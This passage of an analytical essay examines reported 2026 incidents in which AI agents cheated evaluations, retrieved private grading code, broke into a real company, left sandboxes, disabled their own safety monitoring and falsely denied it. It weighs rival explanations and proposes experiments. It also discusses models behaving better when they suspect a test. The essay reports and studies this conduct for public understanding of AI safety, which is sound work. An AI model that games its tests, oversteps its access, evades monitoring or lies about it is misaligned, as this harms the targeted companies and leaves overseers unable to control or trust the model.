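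A simpler explanation is that the agents pursued an assigned goal too hard. According to Noahpinion's *Roundup 87*, OpenAI had told them to be relentless and never give up. Anthropic's incidents look similar. According to Anthropic, each involved a single Claude agent that worked only on its exercise. When the company then edited a transcript to make it clearer that the target was real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm and attacked anyway. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* lists two alignment problems behind the incidents, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

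Over-persistence explains most of what happened in July, but doesn't describe it exactly. An agent that was merely too persistent would have kept trying to use the flaw it had been given, but these agents gave up on the task and pursued the score instead. Persistence also doesn't explain why an agent would ruin its own run to help a stranger, unless it had already given up on its own score.

In *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier*, the economist Daron Acemoglu (2026) blames the way companies train their models for what he calls distorted intelligence. Developers reward a model for measurable results such as satisfied users and finished tasks, according to the Norwegian version of the column, *Vi har bygget en motor* (Agenda Magasin, 2026). To improve its programming or its legal work, they adjust the whole model instead of building a separate one for each job. Acemoglu suspects that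 the model then learns to score well on each measure, with unpredictable side effects on everything else, including cheating, flattery and overconfidence. On this view, the agents in July went beyond their task because of flaws in their training more than any desire to take control.

An experiment with other models supports part of this. Schneier, in *“Emergent Misalignment” in LLMs*, quotes a study in which researchers trained models to write insecure code without telling the user it was insecure. The models then gave malicious advice and claimed that AI should enslave humans, even in conversations unrelated to programming. So training on a narrow task can cause harmful behavior in unrelated areas. But the effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The models had apparently learned something about the intention behind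 the code, which is more specific than the general distortion that Acemoglu describes.

In *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (2026), the economist Joshua Gans replies that the agents were "super AND distorted", and that AI safety researchers have worried about this combination all along. Gans is right. Acemoglu expects a "brittle house of cards" that malfunctions more as people demand more of it, but agents that organised themselves and broke into a company within three days were, in one sense, working very well. Acemoglu's explanation also conflicts less with the rival-agent argument than he suggests, because on that argument, too, unwanted aims would arise from a defect in training. The two differ mainly over whether better training and monitoring would be enough to fix the problem, and Acemoglu sees no convincing sign that they would not.

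Acemoglu and Gans also disagree about the remedy. Acemoglu would confine AI to safe uses. Gans thinks this would stifle experiment and leave what experiment remained to a few organisations. He would rather deal with problems as they appear, as societies do with badly behaved people. The events of July raise doubts about Gans's approach, because OpenAI dealt with a problem on 6 July and it returned two days later. They also show that confinement is hard, since the agents were supposed to be isolated the whole time.

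### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Researchers could run the same model again with one condition changed. The three explanations then predict different things.

| Change | If the agents have aims of their own | If they are too persistent | If training taught them to chase marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task is solvable | They still gather access and allies | They do the task | They still cheat where it is easier |
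| The agents learn early that they have passed | They carry on | They stop | They stop |
| The same model does unrelated work | The same aim reappears | Trouble starts only when something blocks the work | Other faults appear, such as flattery |

The results might be mixed, since a model could have more than one of these problems. A very capable rival might also behave well in all three experiments because it recognised them as experiments.

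The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to find out whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The brief investigation in August could not address either question. Nobody outside OpenAI can run the experiments in the table on the main model, because access to it is restricted.

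What the agents did when they had more power is partial evidence of whether they had aims of their own. Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026) quotes OpenAI's account, in which five agents ran commands on the company's own research computers on 19 July. They used this access to change evaluation settings and retrieve private grading code. They had a chance to pursue any hidden ambition, but they kept trying to get a better score. That counts against the idea that they were rivals with their own aims, though five agents on one day are a small sample.

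### Runaway programs, worms and people

Machines have run out of control before. In August 2012 faulty software at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, sent millions of unwanted orders to the stock market, costing the firm more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. The program repeated one mistake very fast. It did not detect the error, and if the stock exchange had blocked its orders, it could not have tried another way to send them.

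The Morris worm could get past obstacles, but only by fixed methods. It was more independent than the agents of July 2026 in one respect, because it copied itself, while OpenAI started every agent that took part. The agents' cooperation was new. They were supposed to know nothing of each other, but they found a common purpose, divided the work and persuaded reluctant members to take risks. They also weighed objections, which no worm has ever done, and usually overruled them. The same ability allowed one agent to refuse and another to drop a plan after a veto, so argument and training may restrain agents, though neither would work on a worm.

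None of this would be new among people. For years Volkswagen sold diesel cars, about 11 million in all, with software that recognised an emissions test and cut pollution only while the test lasted. The engineers could not pass the test honestly at an acceptable cost, so they cheated. The agents reasoned in much the same way, even excusing themselves because others were doing it. But the engineers were colleagues in an established firm, whereas the agents began as strangers, and hundreds of them were attacking a real company less than three days after the first note on the board.

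### How common such behaviour is

By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). These cases show that the July break-in was not an isolated event, but a rate can't be calculated without knowing how many runs OpenAI examined. The list may also be incomplete. In September, as Willison noted, outside researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, a software distribution service, in May and that the company had not disclosed the attack.

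The problem extended beyond the model that OpenAI locked away. In September the company shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short of company standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). The Wall Street Journal's sources described more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. In October OpenAI disclosed two recent cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied it. OpenAI said that the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026). Persistence alone is a hard explanation to square with the false denial.

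Anthropic put models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off computer environment, and published how often they used login details or files from outside it. Help Net Security reports the results in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026).

| Model | Scenarios in which it went outside the sandbox |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
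| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

This is a large improvement, and it counts against Acemoglu's prediction that such models will malfunction more as developers push them further. It also suggests that at least some of the behaviour responds to better training. The scenarios were meant to tempt the models, so the rate in ordinary work is probably much lower. But a rate for single agents can understate the risk from many. If each agent independently has a 3.1 percent chance of going outside, the chance that at least one does is 27 percent for ten agents and 79 percent for fifty. In July one agent started the message board and another found the login details, and hundreds followed. *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (Bariach, 2026) argues that making models well behaved one at a time is not enough once they collaborate.

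The models may also behave better because they suspect a test. Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models. When the AI Security Institute tested an early version, the model considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). If the same were true in Anthropic's sandbox, a model that behaved perfectly whenever it suspected a test, and went outside in three quarters of the remaining cases, would still score about 3 percent.

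There is no evidence that Mythos 5.2 does this. Opus 5.5 got almost the same score while voicing less suspicion, which suggests that suspicion is not the main reason for the low rate. Suspecting a test can even make behaviour worse. The agents in July knew they were taking a test and set out to cheat the marking. In Anthropic's own incidents, Claude was more willing to attack a real target because it had convinced itself that the target was simulated. By contrast, Security Affairs' *A New Claude’s Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm* describes a research model that began with the same assumption but recognised the name of a real company and treated that company as off limits.

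Records of ordinary work would avoid much of this difficulty, because agents doing ordinary work have less reason to think they are being tested. The companies already have such records, but to turn them into a rate of problems, they would have to publish how many runs they checked, how they chose those runs and how many problems they found.
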